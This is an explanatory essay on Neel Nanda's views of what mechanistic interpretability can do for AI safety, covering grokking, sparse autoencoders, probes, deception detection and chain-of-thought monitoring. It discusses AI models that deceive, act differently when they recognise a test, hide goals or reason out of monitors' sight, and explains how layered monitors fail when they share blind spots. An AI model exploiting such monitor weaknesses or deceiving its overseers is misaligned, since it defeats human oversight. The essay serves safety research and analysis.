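# Neel Nanda's views on what mechanistic interpretability can do for AI safety

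## What did Nanda's early work show, and what did he hope it would lead to?

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal computations. Engineers choose a network's structure, but a training procedure sets its weights, which can number in the billions, by adjusting them until the network performs its task well. Training produces no explanation of how the finished network works. Safety researchers want one because an AI system could behave well for the wrong reasons, for instance because it has learned that someone is watching.

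Nanda finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020, held several research internships and joined the AI company Anthropic, where he worked with Chris Olah, the field's leading figure. After a period of independent research, he moved to DeepMind in early 2023. In those years he pursued ambitious interpretability, which tries to understand a network fully, or almost fully, by reverse-engineering its computations. This was the field's usual goal at the time. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, treats complete reverse engineering as what distinguishes the field, and Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes full understanding as the historical focus of Anthropic's team.

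He has since changed his mind. According to his profile at MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, he grew more pessimistic about the ambitious version in mid-2024. His team now practises pragmatic interpretability, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes as work that starts from a safety problem, measures progress on a testable task and uses the simplest method that works. His earlier hope was based on some real results, the best of which came from studying a very small network that learned to add.

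### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported training small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on simple algorithmic tasks, with some examples held back as a test. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on the test, which usually means a network has memorised its examples. Much later in training, test accuracy rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. It interested safety researchers because a dangerous ability might appear just as abruptly.

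In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated what happens inside the network before the jump. Nanda did most of the reverse engineering himself. The task was addition modulo 113, in which the count starts again from 0 when a sum reaches 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. It had a single layer, with four attention heads (which move information between positions in the input) and 512 neurons. Training included weight decay, which constantly pushes the weights towards smaller values. The network quickly reached 100% accuracy on its training examples, then took around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, to generalise.

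### How the network adds

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns addition into rotation. For inputs a and b, it works like this:

1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. This places each number on a circle. The frequency w equals 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these values through two school identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The result is a rotation by a followed by a rotation by b. Since a full turn leads back to the start, the "modulo 113" comes for free.
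3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the results to get a score for each c. The highest score wins.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when a+b−c is 0 or a multiple of 113, so it is always 1 for the correct answer. The network Nanda studied most closely relied on five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

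A single frequency gives the right answer the top score, but some wrong answers score almost as high, so using five helps tell them apart. For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which is 17 modulo 113. At frequency k = 14, the right answer, 17, scores exactly 1. The wrong answer 25 is off by 8, and 14 × 8 = 112, which is one step short of a full turn, so it scores 0.998. The answer 9, which is off by 8 in the other direction, gets the same score. A gap of 0.002 is too small to be a good basis for choosing an answer. Other frequencies separate these numbers easily. At k = 35, an error of 8 gives almost two and a half turns, so 25 scores −0.990.

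| Frequency k | Right answer, 17 | Wrong answer, 25 | Wrong answer, 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

All five waves peak together only at the right answer. With all five weighted equally, the next-highest answers are 33 and 1, at 2.59 each, and the right answer's lead has grown from 0.002 to 2.41. (The real network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally.)

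The evidence that the network computes this way is unusually good. Nanda and colleagues could describe 433 of the 512 neurons well with a simple formula that used a single frequency. When they replaced the network's output scores with the cosine formula, the error fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores seriously hurt the network's performance, while deleting everything except the five cut the error by 70%. An explanation that merely correlated with the network's behaviour would be unlikely to pass all these tests. In an interview later in 2023, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda called it the learned algorithm he was most confident was actually there.

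### What happened before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies mattered, they could look for them in earlier saved copies of the network, using two measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the five key frequencies remain in its output, so it shows how well the general algorithm works alone. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples without those five frequencies. A memorised answer spreads across all frequencies, so removing five barely affects it. A rising excluded loss therefore means that the network has begun to depend on the general algorithm.

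Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorised. Training error and excluded loss fell together, and the network did not use the key frequencies. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, training and test error stayed flat, so an observer who saw only the network's answers would have thought nothing was changing. But excluded loss was rising and restricted loss had begun to fall, because the rotation algorithm was forming alongside the memorised answers. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, which needed larger weights, and test error fell suddenly, although the algorithm behind the improvement had formed gradually.

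This result is attractive to anyone who fears sudden jumps in AI abilities, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledged a large limitation. They could not have predicted when the jump would come, and their measures need the five frequencies, which they knew only from studying the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes progress measures in general as retrospective in this way but still names grokking as their most complete demonstration. Theory has moved further. According to the same survey, Varma and colleagues explained grokking in 2023 as a competition in which weight decay favours the more efficient of two circuits. They used this account to predict new effects, which they then confirmed, including "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised slips back into memorising.

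### From one small network to large ones

Nanda and colleagues explained one network thoroughly and got broadly similar results when they varied its depth, its training data and the modulus. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that not all transformers add by rotation. They trained two kinds of small transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention held constant. The ordinary one used Nanda's algorithm, which they named the Clock. The other also placed its numbers on circles but used a different method to add them.

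Zhong and colleagues named the alternative the Pizza. The network takes the midpoint between a and b, which lies inside the circle. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. This avoids the multiplication that the Clock needs, but it fails when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then the centre whatever their sum. On a clock face, for example, 12 and 6 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, though the sums are 6 and 8. The Pizza's scores therefore carry an extra factor, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues used that factor to tell the two methods apart. Taking one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, they found that the Pizza formula accounted for about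 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

Someone who had looked only at the circles would have got the second network wrong, and a hopeful researcher might accept a figure like 75%. However, whether these are two algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents both as versions of one approximate Chinese remainder theorem, a method that identifies a number by combining several partial clues. The worked example above fits this account, since k = 14 can barely distinguish numbers that are 8 apart and the other frequencies determine which of them is right.

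The bigger question is whether the findings apply to larger models. Nanda and colleagues wrote that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort and that their measures applied only to small networks on one task. His best evidence that small-scale findings could carry over came from Anthropic, where he had helped discover induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated sequence. If "Neel Nanda" appeared earlier in a text, they help the model predict "Nanda" after the next "Neel". The team found them in toy models with two layers and then in every transformer it examined, up to 13 billion parameters. Nanda told The Inside View that he had since found them in a DeepMind model with 70 billion. This is real support, but explaining one simple mechanism is far from explaining a whole language model.

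Large models also seemed to lack neurons as easy to interpret as those in the adding network. One neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. If so, researchers can't understand a model by studying one neuron at a time. They turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features, which they hoped people could understand.

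Nanda saw early SAE results as a vindication of superposition. In the comments on Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues' *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), he argued that if an SAE finds 16 times as many directions as the model has dimensions, and half of them make sense, the model must hold eight times as many concepts as dimensions. Lucius Bushnaq, another interpretability researcher, answered with an imaginary network that draws animals using fifty settings such as furriness and tail length. An SAE might well find a "giraffe" feature in it, though nothing in the network's drawing routine uses the concept of a giraffe. The debate continued in October 2026 with Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons are readable after all. According to International Business Times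 UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026), Nanda thinks this stretches the word "readable" too far.

### TransformerLens and the MATS scholars

Nanda has influenced the field as much through tools and teaching as through his papers. In 2022 he released TransformerLens, a free software library for studying language models. It loads a publicly available model and lets researchers record any of its activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input. Researchers can also change an activation partway through the computation, and the rest of the network then uses the altered value.

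Activation patching shows why that is useful. Suppose a researcher wants to find where a model represents which landmark a sentence is about. She runs it on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves every activation. Then she runs it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", but overwrites the activation at one layer and one word position with the one she saved. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", that location carries the information that decided the answer. Repeating this for each layer and position gives her a map of where the information travels, though the map alone does not explain what the network computes along the way.

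Other common techniques rely on the same access. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect whether a concept is present. A steering vector is a direction in activation space that they add or subtract to strengthen or weaken a concept.

Nanda also mentored researchers through MATS, which pairs people new to AI safety research with an experienced mentor. He once supervised nine of them at the same time, and according to his MATS profile he now has about 50 alumni. One early project extended the modular-addition analysis to permutations, the ways of reordering a set of objects, to see whether different networks learn the same algorithm. Bilal Chughtai, who worked on it, later co-authored *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, as did Callum McDougall, who ran ARENA, a training course in AI safety engineering, before joining Nanda's group at MATS. 80,000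 Hours, a careers organisation whose podcast interviewed Nanda in 2025, credits him as one of a few people who helped the field grow from a handful of researchers to potentially hundreds.

Some people thought this had gone too far. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie complained that 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA that June were about interpretability. McDougall replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills and that participants left more interested in all kinds of technical safety research.

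### What he hoped for, and the 2023 objection

While still at Anthropic, Nanda wrote *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), which lists 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He spent one to three hours on it and described its contents as scattered, early-stage thoughts. Some of the arguments are about science, such as that researchers could find out why a model gives a bad answer or forecast sudden changes in ability. Others are about institutions, such as that regulators could demand an inspection before release. A discussion group rated faster alignment research highest, followed by auditing a model for deception and auditing a finished model for misalignment in general. Of the highly rated ideas, the group disagreed most about general auditing.

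Nanda was on the hopeful side of that split. Training gives a model feedback on its outputs but not on how it represents its thoughts internally, so a model could learn to deceive flawlessly in what it writes while doing nothing to disguise its activations. He said that if clever aliens were reading his mind, he would have no idea how to think a deceptive thought that escaped their tools. Others in the group replied that a model might avoid deceptive thoughts altogether by acting on habits it had formed earlier, without reflecting on them. They preferred to use interpretability during training, to steer the model away from deception before it became skilled at it. Nanda expected the pressure of training to break any tool used that way. The idea that interpretability would reliably detect deception was close to the centre of his case in 2022, but he had given it up by 2025.

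He was more measured in a February 2023 interview with the podcast AXRP, where he described degrees of success. If a large team could spend two years on one system and notice signs of misalignment, that would be "reasonably useful, not incredibly useful". A method that could detect within a day whether a system was deceptive would be more useful, and automated checks for other alignment researchers would be better still. His strongest guess for how his work might do harm was that insight into networks would help companies build more powerful ones. The induction heads paper already seemed to have influenced one new architecture.

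Segerie's essay began as a reply to Nanda's list, and Nanda gave feedback on it before publication. Its main claim is that almost any safety goal has a more direct route than interpretability. Segerie wrote that if DeepMind ever announced it had caught a model deceiving people, the discovery would most likely have come from ordinary prompting, a black-box method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Segerie also expected the first dangerous systems to need a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and thought this text much easier to monitor than activations.

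He also objected to the internal approach itself. Whether a model is dangerous depends on how its parts work together, so a model can be safe despite having a feature that detects guns, or dangerous even if each of its features is harmless. A deceptive model might also have no plan to find, because it could behave well until an opportunity arose. On forecasting, he pointed out that researchers had explained grokking only after noticing it. That criticism was fair, and Nanda concedes most of it in his own paper.

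Nanda replied briefly in a later note on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. He stood by the basic point that interpretability could help in many ways, and said he largely agreed with the replies by Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, had called Segerie's approach the wrong way to judge new science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone understood it, and that interpretability offered the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning. Shah, of Google DeepMind, described his team's work as a bet on giving researchers new capabilities that they could later use to build alignment techniques.

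These are good reasons to fund basic research, but neither shows that an audit for deception, the item on Nanda's list that Segerie criticized most strongly, would work. Shah also conceded some points. He had become less excited about working out by hand how models perform algorithmic tasks, the kind of work Nanda had become known for. He wanted more projects that apply interpretability to a practical problem, because researchers who have misunderstood the model will then fail visibly. Shah noted in 2023 that some of his colleagues disagreed, but two years later Nanda's team adopted much the same position.

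## Why does Nanda say interpretability will not reliably detect deceptive AI?

In 2022, Nanda was hopeful about interpretability because he thought an AI could fake its words much more easily than its thoughts, so researchers who wanted a highly reliable check for deception should look inside it. In a May 2025 post, he said he no longer believed this.

### What Amodei claimed and what Nanda denies

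Nanda was responding to *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's outward behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. He wants an equivalent of an MRI scan for AI that would probably find any tendency to deceive or seek power, along with many other faults. He would "bet strongly" on having one within 5 to 10 years, and he says Anthropic's goal is that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worries that this may be too slow, because he thinks extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

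Nanda originally wrote his post to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI. After reading Amodei more closely, he decided that Amodei had not explicitly made this claim, and he edited the post to say so but stood by the rest. Their views are closer than the original framing suggested, because Amodei expects developers to use scans alongside other techniques, and detecting "most" problems is a much lower standard than the one Nanda has in mind. They still disagree about whether a scan could become reliable for very advanced AI.

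Nanda thinks that current research paradigms will not produce a highly reliable way to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. He suggests that "highly reliable" means roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He applies this view to black-box methods as much as to interpretability. He complains that people who favour interpretability notice the deep flaws in judging a model by its behaviour, then assume that their own methods have no equally deep flaws. He thinks imperfect methods of both kinds could still add a lot of safety for powerful systems short of superintelligence.

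### His six reasons

Nanda argues that human researchers will never make interpretability truly reliable, but some of his reasons only show that it is unreliable now.

Researchers miss important concepts in a model because superposition makes them hard to find, and tools such as SAEs leave part of the model's activity unexplained. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would put the share found at about 3%. Better tools could raise that share, so this argument applies mainly to the present.

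Scale is another problem, because most of the best results come from toy models or outdated language models. Nanda considers this tractable and expects researchers to solve it by handing much of the work to AI models, though those models will also make mistakes.

The lack of a ground truth will be harder to overcome. Nanda and his colleagues could test their explanation of the network that learned to add against known mathematics. Researchers have nothing equivalent for a language model, so they use indirect measures and can't be sure how much they have understood. They can get around this in part by planting a fault themselves. Amodei describes an Anthropic exercise in which one team planted a fault and several others found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. But a fault that arises naturally may look quite different from a planted one.

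Nanda thinks that models combine some clean, understandable structure with a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviour. If so, a complete explanation may be permanently out of reach. But he also guesses that important abilities, including deception, are in the clean part. If that guess is right, the long tail would do little to stop researchers from finding deception.

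The strongest reason to doubt that interpretability will ever reliably detect deception is that it is hard to prove a negative. Finding a mechanism for deception would be important evidence, but a researcher who finds none may have missed it. Nanda asks whether it would be enough to understand 90% of a model, or 99%, or 99.99%. Better tools would make a missed mechanism less likely, but researchers still would not know when they could stop looking.

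One commenter suggested a way around this: if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. Someone who had taken part in the 2023 dialogue with Nanda agreed in principle, but said that existing explanations accounted for at most 20–50% of the tiny parts of models they described. Nanda was more sceptical. He thought that an SAE's reconstruction of a model could contain information that nobody had interpreted, for example in the exact strength of each feature. He also put the chance that a superintelligence could hide something in a system humans thought they understood at more than 0.1%, which by his own rough standard would use up the whole allowance for error. His main doubt was whether anyone could reach 99.9%, but he said the idea might well help if they did.

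His last reason is that a capable AI might learn to arrange its computations so that researchers cannot read them with their particular tools. This danger would grow as models improve.

Nanda is not very confident that interpretability will never reliably detect deceptive AI, because that claim requires forecasting future research. His largest exception is for research done by AIs. He says he can't reason well about "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center", and thinks it fairly likely that something like this will exist before superintelligence does. This is a big exception, because AI already does a growing share of research at the leading companies. Nanda still expects automated researchers to have more useful work to do than interpretability, such as helping to oversee other AIs.

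### Why several weak monitors may help

Nanda instead proposes combining imperfect defences. A probe that takes little compute could check everything a model does and, when it detects something suspicious, trigger a test that takes more, such as having a second model read the first one's chain of thought. Interpretability could also suggest explanations for strange behaviour, which researchers could then test by other means. It could make black-box tests harder to fool, for instance by steering a model away from the belief that it is being tested. Even a method no more accurate than the others would be useful if it made different mistakes.

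How much such a method adds depends on how much its mistakes differ from those of the other methods. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 attempts to deceive its developers, and each of two monitors misses 100 of them. If the monitors' errors are independent, the second will catch about 90 of the 100 attempts that the first missed. If 50 of the attempts fool both monitors, and each monitor independently misses another 50 of the remaining 950, the second will catch only about 47 of the 100.

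| Monitors checking every attempt | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if 50 attempts fool every monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | about 53 |
| 3 | 1 | about 50 |

Three mediocre monitors together reach 99.9% reliability if their errors are independent, but if they share a blind spot, adding more monitors cannot raise reliability above 95%. Assuming independence is dangerous because a deceptive AI would have good reason to look for that blind spot.

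These figures also assume that every monitor checks every attempt, which takes a lot of compute. If the second monitor checks only what the first one flags, as in the arrangement Nanda describes to save compute, an attempt that gets past either monitor goes undetected. Two independent monitors then miss 190 attempts, more than one monitor alone, although they raise fewer false alarms. Developers can reduce this problem by setting the first monitor to flag anything remotely suspicious.

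Nanda is also more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it is safe. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with most of the post but doubted that this kind of evidence would persuade anyone else. A company deciding whether to withdraw a profitable model will probably want to see the model do something bad.

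### What probes can do

Nanda described himself to 80,000 Hours as a convert to probes, and his team has since tested them at scale. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, describes probes trained to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests involve misuse by people rather than deception by the model, but the paper shows how well probes work under realistic conditions.

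A probe reads activations that the model has to compute anyway, so running one takes very little extra compute. But real requests differ from the examples it was trained on. A simple linear probe scores each token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the scores, so a short harmful request barely changes the average for a very long prompt. Kramár and colleagues' preferred design calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. They trained it only on short prompts, because including long ones made training take 22 times as much compute. They compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a monitor.

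| | Simple linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Missed: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed: attacks that build up over a conversation | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: attacks using known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
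| Missed: attacks disguised by another AI | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The preferred probe had an error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Flash and 6.18% for the simple probe, on a combined measure that penalises false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. It did better on known jailbreaks, while Flash did better on disguised attacks, so the two were worth combining. When Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The margins of error were wide, so the ranking is tentative, but Google has deployed probes in Gemini based on this work.

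This is good evidence for Nanda's idea of using probes as a low-compute first layer, and for his doubts about high reliability. The preferred probe missed more than two in five of the disguised attacks, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt. A superintelligent AI trying to avoid detection would presumably adapt better than any attacker in their tests.

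### The trouble with testing a deception detector

One commenter asked Nanda about a linear probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that had caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. He replied that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations, though he thought it might be possible on a well-studied model in a well-studied domain.

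Six months later he raised a more basic problem with such figures. Testing a detector requires some examples that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have them. The paper is concerned with strategic deception, in which an AI systematically tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. To label an example, a researcher therefore has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

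A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be deceiving its owner, or may just have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues find the same ambiguity in a model that other researchers had trained to assess loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries in more critical language. It might have been planning to fool the monitor or just have picked up a habit of phrasing.

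Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. MASK, a test of honesty in language models, includes a scenario in which the model plays a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also wrote stage directions for itself, such as "I snap to attention". Novelists write lies for their characters without deceiving their readers, and Gemini may have been doing the same. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A similar question applies to Apollo's probe, because one of the probe's tests casts the model as a trading bot that conceals insider trading.

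A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. Yet Gemini almost always dropped its MASK characters when the researchers told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini believed that it was Qwen, its false statements about itself were honest mistakes, and a good deception detector should not flag them.

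A deception probe trained on role-play might still work on real scheming, but nobody can check this without confirmed examples of it. Kramár and colleagues could measure how often their cyberattack probe was wrong because human experts could label the requests. Deception researchers can't yet do the same, and this problem affects black-box detectors just as much.

The clearest labels come from models that state an intention to deceive in their chain of thought. Smith and colleagues consider these labels sound for current models, but a researcher who relies on them will label a model honest whenever it deceives without writing down its intention. The resulting detector might recognise only deception that a person could find by reading the chain of thought.

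### Can people still read what models are thinking?

In May 2025 Nanda thought that monitoring the chain of thought was an easier first step than interpretability for early powerful systems. He knew that the text may not reflect a model's real reasoning, but argued that a model working at the limits of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps, so the text will tend to contain important information. This was a common view at the time. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called such monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

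Shlegeris mainly disagreed with the post on this point. He thought it reasonably likely that the AIs most in need of monitoring would reason in an internal form that people can't read, and his research mostly assumes that chains of thought will be unavailable. Another commenter replied that such internal reasoning would probably still be somewhat interpretable. A third objected that black-box methods look good in published experiments because the models tested haven't been trained hard to appear friendly, as companies' products are. Nanda agreed in principle, but said he had chosen methods that he thought could still work on models trained that way.

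The evidence from 2026 mostly favours Shlegeris. The news was still encouraging in March, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning. By September, safety researchers were saying that OpenAI's new Astra model reasoned less in visible text, according to *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote Korbak and colleagues' paper.

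OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) gives some of the causes. Its researchers measured how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text, which is what the first stage of training teaches, also reason better without writing. Some changes in architecture also improve this unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent.

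Others have reached similar conclusions. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence that models' chains of thought become harder to monitor as the models get better at predicting text. The same post mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything.

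Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its final output. This helped in all three models tested, whose written reasoning had become harder to monitor after other training. However, it doesn't remove a model's ability to reason without writing.

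Nanda's argument about hard tasks may still be correct, but fewer tasks are now hard enough for it to apply. A model could need its chain of thought to prove a theorem but not to decide to mislead someone. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong, as is often the case with deception.

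His ranking was reasonable for the models of 2025, and reading the chain of thought is still an easy check to run. But it is much riskier to rely on for the more capable systems his post was about. That makes interpretability more necessary but no more reliable. Deception probes may even become harder to develop, because researchers get their clearest examples of deception from chains of thought and will have fewer of them if models stop writing down their intentions.

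## What does Nanda want interpretability researchers to do instead?

Nanda's current research programme asks much less of interpretability than a reliable check for deception would. He and his team set it out in two posts in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* covers how to choose and run a project, and its companion, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, covers which problems to work on. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.)

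Nanda's team had been disappointed by work on ambitious interpretability, including its own. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things that safety researchers previously had to imagine, such as recognising a test and behaving well to pass it. The team wants the field to keep reverse-engineering models, but to treat this as one bet among several and judge it by what it allows people to do.

### Choosing a goal and a task

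A project starts from a North Star, a goal that would help make powerful AI safe. The goal usually concerns future models, so researchers can't work on it directly. Instead, they choose a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models and that gives a clear result. For example, they may want to find out whether future models are aligned, meaning that the models will act as their developers intend, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The North Star could be to stop models from acting differently under test, and the proxy task could be to find a current model that does this and suppress the effect. *A Pragmatic Vision* suggests that researchers check their choice of task by asking whether success at it would really convince them that they were closer to the goal.

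Nanda wants researchers to check their work on a task because he thinks they fool themselves easily. The task can be as small as checking one prediction, such as that a certain change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving anyone. But the prediction shouldn't be only about interpretability's own concepts. If a researcher found an SAE feature that seemed to represent "this is a test", his team would be more impressed if she also made a steering vector from test-related prompts and showed that it changed how often the model resorted to blackmail.

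A proxy task can also mislead researchers who optimise for it too hard. The team's example is a lie detector that scores very well on a benchmark by recognising only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Something similar happened in the Anthropic exercise that Amodei described, in which the planted fault was a hidden goal. The researchers looking for it had a dataset that included some obviously suspicious training documents, so some successful solutions amounted to an elaborate document search. The team still admires the exercise but doubts that such solutions would work on a real hidden goal. It advises researchers to keep asking how their task might differ from what they care about, and to change the task when it no longer serves their real goal.

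Once researchers have a task, they should try the simplest methods first, a rule the team calls method minimalism. Simple methods include prompting, reading the chain of thought, probes, steering vectors and prefilling, which means writing the start of a model's answer (such as "My secret plan is") and letting the model continue. Researchers should develop a new method only if these fail, and then compare it with the simple ones. A complicated method is acceptable if it performs better. Which methods count as simple depends partly on the tools a team already has.

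The team is wary of toy models and small, old language models because their quirks may not carry over to modern systems, so it holds projects on them to a higher standard. That standard would now apply to Nanda's own study of the network that learned to add.

### Focused and exploratory projects

In a focused project, researchers choose a North Star and a proxy task at the start. In an exploratory project, they start from curiosity about a promising subject, such as reasoning models or real examples of bad behaviour, and later look for a task to check whether their findings are true and useful.

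Researchers who explore can spend months on something interesting that leads nowhere, so the team sets a time limit in advance, often an ambitious two weeks. It advises researchers to stop every few days and ask what they have learned. If they have no proxy task when the time runs out, they should normally move on, or extend the limit once at most. The team admits that the field might miss some breakthroughs this way, and its members disagree about how much undirected research to do. It argues that the next researcher to join the field should probably be more pragmatic, because so many others already prefer curiosity-driven work.

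A project that Nanda's team supervised at MATS shows how exploration can lead to a hypothesis that researchers can test. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two mostly predicted the same next words, but they differed in a few places, especially at the start of sentences where the reasoning model reconsidered, often with "Wait". When the researchers made the base model continue from "Wait", it could reconsider fairly well too. They guessed that training had mainly taught the reasoning model when to use abilities the base model already had. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to reconsider. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

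Two weeks would have been too short for some good projects. Christina Lu, working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, began with the vague question of what a model's "Assistant" character is, and her team explored for a month or two without a clear goal. They found a direction in activation space that seemed to correspond to the character, and only then used it for tasks such as making models harder to jailbreak. Lindsey told Nanda's team that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful along the way. Nanda's team thinks he can work this way because he has excellent judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

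### Sparse autoencoders lose to ordinary probes

Nanda's team learned the value of proxy tasks from its own work on SAEs. The team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, and measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reproduce a model's activations while using only a few features at a time. SAEs got better by this measure, but nobody knew how accurate one had to be before it was useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), a talk about the two posts, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

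The team then tried a practical task. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to recognise harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. An ordinary linear probe can use everything in the activations at one layer, whereas the SAE probes used between one and 50 of the SAE's features. The researchers expected this restriction to help on unfamiliar data, since a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

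They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from different sources. Some of the harmful test prompts used jailbreaks absent from training. Some harmless ones contained harmful text but asked for something innocuous, such as repeating it in capitals. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

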